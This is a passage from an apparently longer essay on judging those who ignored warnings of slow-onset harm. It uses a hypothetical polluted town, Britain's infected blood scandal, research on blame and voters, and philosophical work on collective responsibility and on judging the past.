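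This defence is weaker where there was a warning. The engineer had already warned everyone in the report that solvent might reach the wells, so someone who reads the report and then learns that it did has not discovered a new possibility. The bridge experiment supports this. Students at the planning hearing were told all about the danger of a flood, and most still thought it too unlikely to justify the operator. Both groups of students knew a flood was possible, so that knowledge cannot explain why those at the trial were harsher.

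### Rebuilding the file

A fair judge would try to reconstruct what the decision-makers knew at the time. For the town, this means the engineer's report, any surveys that found nothing, the objections of other experts and the cost of sealing the site. It also means the other warnings the council received at about the same time, including those that proved false, because they show how many warnings the council had to weigh alongside the engineer's and how reliable such warnings usually were. If the council failed to ask for information it could easily have obtained, the judge should add what a reasonable inquiry would have found. Otherwise a council could improve its defence by gathering less information.

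The judge would then estimate from that file how likely the harm looked and compare the estimate with the threshold for acting at that date. Ideally, the judge would not know the outcome. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this would be practical, since jurors can usually guess from the fact that there is a trial that an accident occurred. Hiding the outcome is harder still with asbestos or leaded petrol, whose history many people already know, and everyone at Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry knew that the blood had infected people.

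Researchers might reduce the effect of hindsight by removing the names of the substances from old reports, mixing the sound warnings with false alarms, and asking scientists from other fields how likely each harm seems. Mazur's collection of controversies would be a good source, since it includes both kinds. If the scientists rated a warning that came true as no more likely than the false alarms, it was probably less clear at the time than it looks now. If they consistently rated it as more likely, it would be a weak defense of those who ignored it to say that the warning is clear only in hindsight.

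Judging people who delayed only by the evidence on file at the time does not always favour them. A reader of Doll's 1955 study of lung cancer at Turner Brothers would still conclude that the company had to do more to protect its workers, even without knowing how many people asbestos would later kill.

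## How late action is judged

Many of those who ignored a warning eventually acted. Britain, for example, banned asbestos a century after a factory inspector first warned about it. Late action helps some people but comes too late for others, so people judging it afterward can see it as a rescue or as proof that somebody should have acted sooner.

### What late action changes

In the invented town, if the engineer is right, sealing the factory site in 2000 prevents 50 million of the 100 million in harm. Including the 10 million cost of sealing, the town loses 60 million in all. It would have lost 100 million by never sealing and only 10 million by sealing in 1980. The council of 2000 therefore deserves credit for saving the town 40 million, while the earlier councils are responsible for the 50 million lost by waiting.

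By 2010 it may be too late for sealing to be worth its cost. If the evidence still supports a probability of 15%, sealing has an expected benefit of 3.75 million, so the council is right to refuse, though it may still have to pay for something cheaper, such as testing the water. This does not excuse the council of 1980, which gave up an expected benefit of 15 million to save 10 million. It would have had a defence if it had been waiting for a study. A councillor who served in both years could be right to refuse sealing in 2010 and still be to blame for not sealing in 1980.

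Late action can also be evidence of why people delayed. A council that seals the site soon after a new survey may have been waiting in good faith for better evidence. If it seals the site only after a journalist finds the old report, it was more likely waiting to see whether anyone would notice. The council's case is stronger if it said in advance what would change its mind. DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs looks better because the company had promised to follow the evidence, though people can argue about how long the evidence had been good enough.

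Preventing further harm does not repair the harm already done. People who fell ill before 2000 gain nothing from the seal. The town may owe them treatment, money or an honest account of what happened, and if it refuses, it commits a new wrong, which dates from the refusal. Britain's infected blood scandal shows how much this can matter.

### Infected blood in Britain

Britain's National Health Service gave patients infected blood and blood products for decades. Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the public inquiry, summarises his findings in the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Overview and Recommendations* (2024). About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders, including some 380 children, caught HIV, and three quarters of these 1,250 people have died. About 26,800 people caught hepatitis C from transfusions, often after surgery or childbirth. More than 3,000 deaths are attributable to infected blood,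 blood products and tissue.

Many of the people with bleeding disorders caught these viruses from Factor 8 concentrate, a treatment made from the pooled plasma of many donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. The table lists some of Langstaff's criticisms with the dates when he thinks the dangers became known.

| Date | What experts knew | What Langstaff criticises |
|---|---|---|
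| Mid-1940s | Blood and plasma could transmit hepatitis, which could kill | Allowing imports of high-risk concentrate from 1973; making British concentrate from larger pools |
| Mid-1970s | Another virus, later named hepatitis C, caused most hepatitis after transfusions and might do serious long-term damage | Telling patients that this hepatitis was mild; failing to screen donors by indirect tests |
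| Mid-1982 | Whatever caused AIDS might spread through blood and blood products | Deciding in July 1983 to keep importing concentrate; delaying HIV screening |

For decades the government maintained that nobody had done wrong and that patients had received the best available treatment, both of which the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Second Interim Report on Compensation* identifies as official lines. According to the inquiry, Stephen Dorrell, health secretary in the mid-1990s, told a fellow MP that patients had received the best treatment available "in the light of medical knowledge at the time". *After decades of denial the government must finally do right*, an opinion piece in The House, complained that government lawyers were still arguing in their closing submissions to the inquiry that critics were relying on hindsight.

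Hindsight does distort judgement, and doctors in 1975 had never heard of HIV, so the hindsight defence deserves an answer. Langstaff bases his criticisms on what people knew when they made each decision, not on how many patients later died. He objects to the imports of 1973 because people already understood the imported concentrate to be less safe than British treatments. He objects to the larger pools because it was well known that they would make infection much more likely.

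He also argues that officials should have asked whether there was a real risk that blood could transmit AIDS, rather than looking for conclusive proof of its cause. A town council would make the same mistake if it refused to seal a site until it was certain that the wells were in danger. Officials made a related mistake when they delayed screening while they evaluated which of several reasonably good tests was best. Waiting for a study can be a good defence when the delay does little harm, but here patients went on catching the viruses.

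The claim that patients received the best available treatment was at least partly true, because concentrate let many people with haemophilia treat their bleeding at home. But Langstaff lists safer options that doctors could have used more, including cryoprecipitate (an older blood product), the drug DDAVP and postponing non-urgent operations. Doctors also failed to tell patients about the risks and the alternatives. That was wrong even where concentrate was the best choice, because patients had a right to decide for themselves.

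Langstaff finds that the disaster "could largely, though not entirely, have been avoided". He also judges the decisions, adding that it should have been. Some infections would presumably have happened anyway, since many patients needed transfusions to live and scientists did not identify the hepatitis C virus until 1988.

His boldest finding is that if officials had funded research on killing viruses in concentrate, British manufacturers would probably have been inactivating hepatitis viruses at least partly by about 1980 or 1981. The same treatment would have removed active HIV, with rare exceptions, so heeding the old warning about hepatitis would also have protected patients from a virus that nobody yet knew existed. Officials could be excused for not knowing about HIV, but they knew that pooled plasma spread viruses and could have foreseen that it might spread one not yet identified.

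This finding is also the most exposed to hindsight bias. Langstaff knew that manufacturers later learned to kill the viruses, which may make earlier success look more likely than it was. He replies, in effect, that the work needed no new technology, which makes his estimate more credible but still an estimate. He had also received more than four thousand statements, many from victims and their families, so he could hardly have judged the decisions without thinking of the outcome.

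The criticism of doctors at Treloar's, a school in Alton with its own haemophilia centre, depends less on such estimates. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), only about 30 of the 122 pupils with haemophilia who attended between 1970 and 1987 are still alive. Staff were examining pupils for signs of AIDS from February 1983, so they cannot claim that they had never considered it, but they did not change the treatment until November 1984, when they switched to heat-treated commercial concentrate. They had no general system for telling parents about the risk of infection.

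### The decades after the infections

Langstaff lists the later conduct of governments and health services separately from the decisions that infected people, and says it "compounded" the harm. Officials repeatedly told victims they had received the best treatment, destroyed some documents and lost others, and refused compensation, saying nobody had been at fault. Until 2017, governments also refused to hold a public inquiry.

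It matters to judge the original decisions separately from their later defence because the excuses are different. A health official in 1983 could say that the evidence on AIDS was new and confusing. An official who repeated the government's line in 1995 had years of evidence and no medical emergency to deal with. Someone could therefore forgive the first official and blame the second, who may have had no part in the original decisions. A later cover-up does not prove that those who made the first decisions were guilty, because people also conceal things to protect an institution or to avoid paying compensation.

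Concealment can also happen without a conspiracy. Langstaff attributes much of it to institutional defensiveness and to groupthink among civil servants and ministers. BTW Media notes that he did not describe a few people coordinating a single plot. An official who copies last year's reply to a victim's letter may believe the reply is true. This is culpable ignorance if the official had reason to check.

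The long wait for an inquiry also made past decisions harder to judge. By the time Langstaff began, papers had disappeared, and some of the decision-makers had died or were too ill to give evidence. The missing papers might have helped the accused as well as their critics. A government that put off an inquiry for decades has little claim to the benefit of the doubt about papers lost in the meantime. A doctor who died in 1990 has a stronger claim, having had no part in that delay.

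Some of the later failures caused new physical harm. Health services took weeks, months and sometimes years to tell people they were infected. When universal screening for hepatitis C began, nobody traced the patients who had already received infected blood. People who did not know they had a virus could not seek treatment in time or avoid passing it on. Like the town's council in 2000, officials missed a chance to prevent harm that was still avoidable.

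Compensation came slowly even after the inquiry had started. According to the Hepatitis C Trust's *The Infected blood inquiry*, Langstaff recommended interim payments of £100,000 in July 2022, and the government made them available that October. In April 2023 he recommended that a full compensation scheme start work by the end of the year, but the government said it would wait for his final report, which came out in May 2024. Parliament later created an Infected Blood Compensation Authority, which pays under fixed rules without deciding whether any particular person was at fault.

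The UK Government published its response to the final report on 14 May 2025, almost a year after receiving it, and has since reported its progress online, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Inquiry Report*. The response describes groups in Scotland and Wales working out how to carry out the recommendations, and a team in Northern Ireland with a similar task. Langstaff wrote an additional report on compensation.

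Like late prevention, late compensation reaches fewer people with each year of delay. Of about 22,000 people with chronic hepatitis C from transfusions between 1970 and 1991, only 2,700 were alive at the end of 2019. Many of the rest would have died of other causes by then. A scheme can still pay the families of those who died, but it cannot give the patients the money or acknowledgement they were waiting for.

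### Accepting and deflecting blame

British ministers may have thought that admitting fault would lose them public support. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here*, found that leaders do better by accepting blame than by passing it on. In one of their experiments, described in the article's *Supplemental Information* and completed by 871 participants, people read that a highway bridge had collapsed at rush hour. State officials had known for several years that it was in poor condition and had done nothing. In all three versions of the story, the governor promised to inspect the state's bridges and make repairs. In one he also accepted blame, in another he also blamed the state's transport department, and in the third he did neither.

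Miller and Reeves's experiments also covered a flood, a heat wave and the lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. Across the experiments, people gave more support to leaders who accepted blame, mainly because they saw them as better leaders. Deflecting blame either had no effect or reduced support. These results held when Miller and Reeves accounted for the severity of the crisis and the leader's party.

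A health minister might still have had reasons to keep quiet. The governor in the story lost nothing by accepting blame. The British government, however, was refusing compensation on the grounds that there had been no fault, and an admission would have removed its reason for refusing. The participants also judged the governor soon after a sudden accident. A minister who apologises for decisions made forty years earlier takes little personal risk, so people may give the apology less credit.

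Governors who say they were responsible could gain public support whether they were innocent or negligent, so greater support does not show that a leader deserves less blame. An apology is more informative if it names what went wrong. In its *Statement on the Infected Blood Inquiry report*, NHS Blood and Transplant, which now runs England's blood service, apologised for the delay in hepatitis C screening and for collecting blood from prisoners until 1984. It thereby conceded that the blood services could have acted differently, which a general expression of regret would not have done.

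### Slow decisions and moral credit

People seem to give less credit for a right decision if it took a long time. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people about two men, Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash. Justin decides quickly what to do, and Nate only after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men handed in the wallet, but the worse character when both kept the money.

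Critcher and colleagues explain this by arguing that people infer motives from the speed of a decision. A quick decision looks certain, as if the person felt little temptation to do otherwise, while a slow one suggests that good and bad motives were nearly balanced. In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if he can adopt her son. She has reason to suspect his intentions. The students judged her more harshly if she accepted within three seconds than if she took three days. They judged her slightly better if she refused within three seconds, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

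An earlier study found that people judged a hospital director who refused to pay for a sick child's transplant more harshly the longer he deliberated. But when Critcher and colleagues repeated it with 181 students, the students wanted to punish him more if he refused quickly. In another version, a director who quickly agreed to save the child scored 7.21 for moral character, against 6.98 for one who agreed slowly. People do seem to think less of someone who is slow to do the right thing, but the effect was small in this test and uncertain in Pamela's case.

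If these results extend to slow-onset harms, a council that sealed the site in 2000 after decades of argument would get less credit than one that sealed it the week it first read the report. A council that refused after a long debate might be blamed less than one that dismissed the report immediately. But nobody came to harm while Nate was deciding, and the participants were judging seconds or days of thought, whereas a council that takes twenty years has usually spent very little of that time thinking.

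The experiments also involved choices where the right answer was fairly obvious. Critcher and colleagues point out that people who know a moral issue well may not realize that others need time to understand it. Later judges, who grew up knowing that asbestos kills, are especially at risk of this mistake. When a warning is uncertain, a council that spends six months having the measurements checked may be acting out of care rather than temptation. Judging the council by what it did in those months is fairer than judging it by the length of the delay.

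### Voters on relief and prevention

Politicians may also act late because voters reward them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

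Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by about $7 over the next four-year election cycle. Allowing for interest and the gradual wearing out of flood defences, they put the total benefit at about $15. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for projects the government chose to fund. The next project might have been worth less, but even a much smaller benefit could have justified its cost.

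Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. People may notice a cheque more than a public work, whether the work comes before or after a disaster, so voters' failure to reward prevention doesn't show that they dislike it.

Surveys suggest that many people want more disaster prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), and 69% said prevention should have priority, while 20% chose relief. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had or had not increased spending on each. They were told that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support more than three times as much as spending more on relief.

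People can easily favour prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures against natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums put forward by state legislatures over a similar period. With only eleven cases, the difference means little, but the approval rate counts against the idea that voters refuse to pay for prevention.

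Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, found slightly weaker support. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Those given no extra information put a median of 48% toward preparation, still far more than the American government's actual share. Participants who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparation on average. People who had lived through disasters did not favor preparation more than others did, which suggests that experience alone does not lead voters to value prevention.

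These findings are compatible if voters like prevention but do not know who has funded it. The participants who judged the imaginary governors read what each had done, whereas few real voters know whether the president has improved a levee. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this will not advertise prevention, so voters will have no chance to reward it.

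All three studies concern disasters that most people can picture, such as floods, storms and epidemics. A politician who prevents a slow-onset harm has even less to show for it. A council that seals a factory site in 1980 cannot point to a visible disaster that the seal prevented, and even if the engineer is right, the people it protects would not have been harmed for decades.

### When success makes the danger look invented

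Successful prevention can also damage the reputation of the people who called for it, because when the harm does not come, it may look as if there was never any danger. This is called the preparedness paradox. Before 2000, programmers around the world repaired software that could have failed because it stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and some people later called the work an overreaction.

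Suppose the town seals the site in 1980, when the evidence puts the engineer's chance of being right at 15%, and the wells are clean in 2020. They would be clean whether she was right or wrong, so the probability should stay at 15%. The decision to seal the site was right in either case. A critic would be mistaken to say that the clean wells prove the money was wasted. A councillor would also be mistaken to boast of having saved the town 100 million, since there is an 85% chance that the seal prevented nothing.

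If every harm that failed to arrive counted as a success for precaution, no one could identify a false alarm. One way to tell the two apart is to look at places the precaution did not reach. After the American swine flu campaign of 1976, most of the population remained unvaccinated and no epidemic came, which is good evidence of a false alarm. Before the ozone treaty took effect, the hole over Antarctica had already shown that the danger was real. The software repairs are harder to judge this way, because some firms that made no repairs may have been using programs that others had already fixed.

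Because of the paradox, people who act late can get more credit than people who act early, even though they deserve less. If the engineer is right, a council that seals the site in 1980 saves the town the most, yet it may look as if it wasted 10 million on a scare. If the town waits until 2000, when solvent has begun to appear in the groundwater, everyone can see the danger and the council can present itself as the town's rescuer. The 1980 council could protect its reputation by drilling a test borehole inside the sealed area. If solvent turned up there later, the town would know what the seal was holding back.

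## Judging a whole society and earlier generations

When a council or a board of directors ignores a warning, historians can look up who made the decision. Critics also say that "society" or earlier generations ignored a warning. A society contains millions of people, most of whom never read the warning and could have done little about it alone, and many of them are dead by the time the harm is plain. Critics who say this have to explain whom they blame and why it is fair to blame people who lived so long ago.

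### Strangers who fail to act together

In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether people who happen to be in the same place can be to blame as a group for doing nothing. In one of her examples, strangers in an underground carriage watch one passenger attack another. Held thinks the group is to blame if any reasonable person could see what it had to do and that doing it would very probably work. If the right action was unclear, the strangers may still be to blame for not organising themselves to choose one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes her example of three pedestrians who find a man bleeding from the leg in a collapsed building but never agree on what to do first, so nobody helps him.

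Held also requires that people know what they are doing. Schmid (2016) recounts her illustration in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. Someone who throws explosives through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even without knowing anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell that a stranger has wired to a bomb is not responsible for the death. A society that nobody warned about a slow-onset harm is in much the same position as the person who rings the doorbell.

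The main objection is that no member of the group could have acted alone. Schmid changes the example so that the attacker is stronger than any one passenger, though two together could stop him. Held argues that if the group is responsible for failing to act, every member is too, perhaps in different proportions. But a passenger can hardly be blamed for not overpowering a man nobody could overpower alone. Each passenger could have tried to bring the others together, but failing to do that looks like an individual fault rather than a fault of the group. Schmid also imagines a passenger who calls on the others for help and gets no answer. This passenger belongs to the group that failed but does not seem at all to blame.

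Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, worries that a loose notion of group blame would blame too many people. If two people could have lifted a girder off an injured man, in one sense any two people who didn't lift it contributed to his death, including people who had never heard of him. Petersson therefore wants to blame only groups that can count as agents. A group meets his fairly low standard if its members think of themselves as part of a unit that can act and this explains what they do. Some groups that did nothing meet it. Schmid similarly thinks that strangers can fail as a group if they are jointly aware of what they should be doing together. A passenger who called for help is then free of personal blame, while one who looked away is to blame for the whole group's failure.

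The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that any of this is necessary. It argues that the injured man needed one sensible person to take charge, so Held's example raises questions only about individuals.

These philosophers disagree about whether a further, collective kind of blame exists, but each allows for blaming a person who could have helped to start a joint effort and did not try. Suppose residents of the invented town can force the council to seal the factory site by collecting 1,000 signatures. At a probability of 15%, the expected benefit of sealing it in 1980 is 5 million more than the cost, so a successful petition is worth 5,000 per signature to the town. A resident who understands the danger but refuses to sign because one signature achieves nothing alone has a poor excuse, since all the other residents could say the same. If only fifty people have heard of the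 engineer's report, they are too few for the petition to succeed, and their duty is to tell the others.

Petersson points out in the 2008 version of *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* that Held and her followers drew their conclusions from small groups and applied them to large ones. Passengers in an underground carriage can all see the attack and one another, but a warning in an inspector's annual report may reach only a few hundred readers, and a memo to a company's management only a dozen. But a country already has a parliament, newspapers and trade unions, so its citizens do not have to organise from nothing, and with a slow-onset harm they have years rather than minutes to act.

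Governments facing a global harm resemble Held's passengers more closely, since no authority is above them. In the 1980s each could truthfully say that it could not stop global warming alone. But by the end of 1988 all UN members had been warned of the danger, and the previous year's ozone treaty had shown that governments could organise themselves against this kind of harm.

### What different groups knew and could do

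Saying that "society" ignored the warnings about asbestos puts the directors of Turner Brothers, who tried to suppress Doll's study, in the same group as the workers who breathed the dust. The table compares the usual position of four groups when a warning of slow-onset harm arrives.

| Group | What it usually knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Reports from their own inspectors and scientists, with the power to demand more | Ban or tax the product, pay for research, negotiate with other governments |
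| Firms | Their own health records and experiments, sometimes before anyone else | Protect workers, publish results, change or withdraw the product |
| Experts | The evidence in their own field, often before governments | Publish, warn people with power, check one another's work |
| Citizens | What newspapers, advertisements and officials told them | Vote, campaign and buy something else, with little effect alone |

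Governments usually have the weakest excuse, because they can both investigate a danger and act on it. Fear of being voted out may explain why elected leaders did not ban a popular product, but it does not explain a failure to investigate, since ordering a study of 363 workers takes little political courage.

A firm can argue that if it alone had stopped selling leaded petrol, its rivals might have taken its customers and the air would have been no cleaner. That is a reason to ask for a law that binds every firm, but it does not excuse a firm that fights such a law or hides what it knows. Experts may understand a danger without being able to remove it, so a scientist who publishes the evidence, takes it to people in power and answers their questions has probably done enough. Robert Kehoe did much worse than stay silent, because he spent decades assuring the public that the lead in their bodies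 was natural.

Citizens differ so much that a single verdict on them is nearly always unfair to somebody. Petersson discusses a proposal by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö to punish whole populations for disasters they caused, on the model of strict liability. Petersson replies that the law mostly uses strict liability to arrange compensation and prevent harm, not to decide who deserves punishment. His reply suggests, more modestly, that a country may have to pay for a harm out of taxes even if most of its taxpayers are not to blame for it.

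### Private individuals after 1990

Philosophers who hold that ignorance about greenhouse gases stopped being an excuse in 1990 usually have governments in mind. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, argues that private individuals may still have had that excuse after 1990, and may have it well into the future. Wündisch applies this to people with little access to information and potentially also to highly educated people who can read almost any report.

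That seems surprising, but it is easy to confuse two kinds of ignorance. Anyone who followed the news in the 1990s could learn that the world's emissions were probably dangerous, but it was much harder to learn whether one more car journey would hurt anybody. Wündisch considers and rejects the objection that people who cannot work this out can rely on experts. There is some reason to reject it, because climate scientists study the effect of total emissions and seldom tell a driver what a particular journey does. In the 1990s the driver would also have seen oil companies' advertisements about how uncertain the science was.

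But people can have a reason to reduce their contribution to a harm even if they don't know what effect it has. Suppose 10,000 households in the town pour used solvent down the drain, and together this has a 15% chance of causing 100 million in harm. The expected harm is 15 million, or an average of 1,500 per household. A household that can take its solvent to a depot for 50 should do so, even though it cannot know whether its bottle will matter. This reasoning would fail if the wells were already so polluted that another bottle made no difference, but it applies to warming because each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little more.

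Economists' estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide vary widely, so a person could reasonably be unsure whether it was worth giving up a visit to relatives who live far away. Doubt is less reasonable when a change requires almost no sacrifice. When voting, however, people only need to know that total emissions are dangerous and that governments can limit them. Wündisch's argument therefore seems most convincing for private choices that require a large sacrifice, and least convincing for well-informed people who opposed any public measure. Even they may have had more causes to consider than anyone could study.

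### Williams and the relativism of distance

The second difficulty is that the people being judged may have lived long ago. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that words such as "right" and "wrong" were inappropriate for the outlooks of some past societies. He asked what sense there was in imagining oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of its injustices. His view, which he called the relativism of distance, applies only to ways of life that are no longer a real option. No group today could live as Bronze Age chiefs or medieval samurai without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality. Williams did not claim that such outlooks were right for the people who held them.

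Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams is wrong to let people judge a society only if they could adopt its outlook. She sees no reason why being able to adopt an outlook should decide whether one may criticise it. She also argues that this test rules out judgements Williams meant to allow. People today could not sincerely live as the Victorians did, yet Williams did not mean to put the Victorians beyond judgement. Nor could a group of Western liberals recreate the outlook of a Yemeni village, though Williams thought that all societies existing today can judge one another. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, replies that a different reading of what Williams meant by an "outlook" can answer her criticisms.

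This dispute hardly affects the verdict on missed warnings, because Williams's view does not cover them. *Bernard Williams on the history of ethical views and practices* notes that he applied it only to fairly large systems of belief and made an exception for judgements about social justice. The factory owners of 1898 disagreed with Lucy Deane about what asbestos dust was doing to workers, or did not care to find out. People still disagree in that way about new materials, and the owners did not live by a moral system that has since disappeared. Whether workers should bear the risks of their employers' profits is also a question of social justice.

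### Ideas that were not yet available

Fricker keeps a narrower limit, which applies only to blame. She imagines a schoolmaster a few decades ago who regularly canes boys. He takes no pleasure in it and thinks it is right, as nearly everyone around him does. Fricker thinks the caning was wrong but he is not to blame, because the moral idea he needed to recognize this was out of reach in his time and culture. She does blame a colleague who saw that caning was brutal and kept doing it, and a teacher today who is too insensitive to see what everybody else sees.

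This makes Fricker stricter than Gideon Rosen, who would excuse nearly anyone who thought carefully and reached the wrong moral conclusion in good faith. She would excuse such a person only if the mistake came from the period or culture. Nor does she think that living long ago is enough to excuse someone. In her view, Henry VIII is to blame for having Anne Boleyn executed, because plenty of people in Tudor England knew there was something wrong with killing one's wife.

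A recorded warning does not usually defeat this defence by itself, because most warnings about slow-onset harms contain facts, and Fricker's limit concerns moral ideas. In 1898 Britain already employed inspectors to protect factory workers, so the idea that workers should not die of their jobs was ordinary. People lacked firm knowledge that asbestos was killing workers. The manufacturers therefore cannot use Fricker's defence. They can only plead ignorance of the facts, and the warnings steadily weakened that plea.

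Greenhouse gases are a harder case. In 1965 a politician could accept every fact in the report to President Johnson and still never have thought that people living a century later had any claim on present energy policy, an idea no one could get from a temperature forecast alone. Even if a few scientists or philosophers already had it, Fricker's standard for blame is the ordinary moral thinking of the time, and exceptional thinkers do not raise that standard for everyone else. She asks whether protests from one schoolboy, or five, or ten, would have made the schoolmaster's ignorance blameworthy, and expects no agreed answer.

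Laws, speeches and newspapers, as well as the warning itself, can show that a moral idea was ordinary at the time. By the end of 1988, there is good evidence that governments were familiar with the idea of protecting the climate for future people. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution whose title refers to protecting the climate "for present and future generations of mankind". No member government could later say that duties to future people were beyond the thinking of its time.

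Fricker allows a milder criticism, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment, of people who fail to take up an idea before it becomes ordinary. If the schoolmaster complacently keeps using corporal punishment while more and more people attack it, one can be disappointed in his lack of imagination without blaming him. This fits some politicians of the 1970s rather well. They had heard people argue for the interests of future generations but, like most of their colleagues, did not take the argument seriously.

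In *It was a Different Time*, Archer and Matheson consider how far such excuses extend to leaders. They discuss Winston Churchill, who ordered India to keep exporting food during the Bengal famine of 1943. His defenders say that we should not judge him by today's standards. Archer and Matheson reply that a national leader does more than most people to shape the dominant views of the time, so it is less plausible that he was blameless for his moral ignorance. Some of his contemporaries also condemned him, including the Viceroy of India, who called his attitude to India and the famine "negligent, hostile and contemptuous".

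The same reply can be made to companies that spread doubt. A driver in 1950 could fairly say that everyone thought leaded petrol was safe, but Ethyl could not, because the research it paid for was one of the main reasons people thought so.

Archer and Matheson add that having an excuse for what someone did is not a reason to celebrate them. Even if the inventors of leaded petrol had been entirely innocent, that would not mean they deserved the admiring histories Americans wrote about them.

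### Appiah's three signs

In "What will future generations condemn us for?" (2010), a newspaper essay, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. The first is that people have already heard the arguments against it. The second is that its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than offer moral arguments. The third is that its supporters avoid facts that would force them to face what is wrong with it, which Appiah calls strategic ignorance. Slavery was one of his past examples, and his candidates for future condemnation included prisons and industrial meat production.

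Leaded petrol showed all three signs by the end of 1925. Critics had made their case at the Washington conference, the manufacturers had answered that there was no alternative, and General Motors had put the product on sale without first testing the danger to the public.

False alarms can show some of the same signs. During the false alarm of 1977, saccharin's defenders appealed to necessity, saying that diabetics and dieters had no other sweetener. Necessity can also be a good argument, as it was for coal in 1900. Strategic ignorance is probably the most useful sign of an ignored warning, since people who are confident that a product is safe have less reason to avoid testing it. Defenders of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could point to large studies that tested for a link with autism and found none.

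Appiah found his three signs by looking back at practices that people now condemn, and writers collect missed warnings the same way. Nobody has counted the practices that showed all three signs but were never condemned. Even when the signs correctly predict what people will condemn, those people can be unfair to their ancestors.

### How people judge the distant past

*The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* reports two experiments on when people stop applying today's moral standards to past actions. Participants judged various wrongs committed at times ranging from the medieval period to the present day. In the first experiment, the longer ago an action took place, the less blameworthy participants thought it was, and the less likely they were to say their own standards applied. The decline was less steep for very harmful actions, such as sexual assault.

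The second experiment found the same pattern. Participants' beliefs about what someone in the past could have known helped to explain both how much they blamed that person and whether they applied their own standards. According to the preprint of *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments*, the relevant knowledge was that the action was wrong, and these beliefs explained only part of the effect. Ordinary people therefore seem to reason somewhat as Fricker does, though they also consider how much harm an action did.

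Other research suggests that time softens judgement even where moral ideas have hardly changed. *A Tale of Two Tweets* (Dawson, Williams and Wilson, 2023) reports three experiments in which 2,296 participants judged a public figure for past racist posts on social media. They were less harsh when more time had passed, and when the person had been younger at the time of posting. Social media are too recent for anyone to claim that racism was acceptable when the posts appeared, so participants may have thought that the person had changed. Liberals were less forgiving of posts against Black people, and conservatives were less forgiving of posts against white people.

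The effect does not seem to be limited to Western students. The anthropologist Daniel Fessler and his colleagues studied seven societies, from rural New Guinea to urban California, for *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. According to Neuroscience News' *Distance and Time Soften Moral Judgments*, people everywhere thought lying, theft and assault were wrong, but less wrong if they had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority had approved of them.

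Some findings conflict with these. A 2008 study, based on the theory that people think about distant things more abstractly, found that people judged distant actions more extremely than near ones. In four experiments, Gong and Medin (*Construal levels and moral judgment*, 2012) prompted people to think more abstractly or more concretely, and found that concrete thinking led to more extreme judgements.

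People may also protect their own group by seeing its past wrongs as distant. *Close or Distant Past* cites research in which Germans who saw the Holocaust as more remote in time felt less collective guilt, which predicted less willingness to make amends. Citizens of a country that industrialized early might likewise have a motive to think of 1965 as a very long time ago.

If people blame the distant past less partly because of what they believe was known then, a well-documented warning should limit the effect of time. Someone who reads Yandell Henderson's 1925 prediction about leaded petrol can no longer assume that nobody could have known. Leaded petrol also did grave harm, which should slow the decline in blame too. This is an inference, since neither experiment included a warning. The participants' beliefs were also about whether people knew an action was wrong, whereas Henderson's warning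 was about what lead would do. The finding may still apply, because most readers will assume that people in 1925 knew it was wrong to poison the public. A warning might have less effect on blame for greenhouse gases in 1965, when both the danger and the duty were less clear. Some leniency towards the distant past would probably remain even if the warning were perfectly documented, since beliefs about knowledge explain only part of the effect.

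### Wrongs that continue

Blame may weaken over time regardless of what people knew. Douglas (2019), in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, considers the view that people become less culpable for what they did when young as they lose their psychological connections with their younger selves. His example is Oskar Gröning, an SS administrator at Auschwitz who guarded and sorted the prisoners' belongings. On this view, an old man might deserve little punishment for what he did in his twenties. Douglas argues that it may still be permissible to punish him for failing, year after year, to put right what he had done.

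A councillor who hid the engineer's report in 1980 might likewise deserve less blame for hiding it by 2020. But he also kept quiet for those forty years while people drank the water, and some of that silence is recent.

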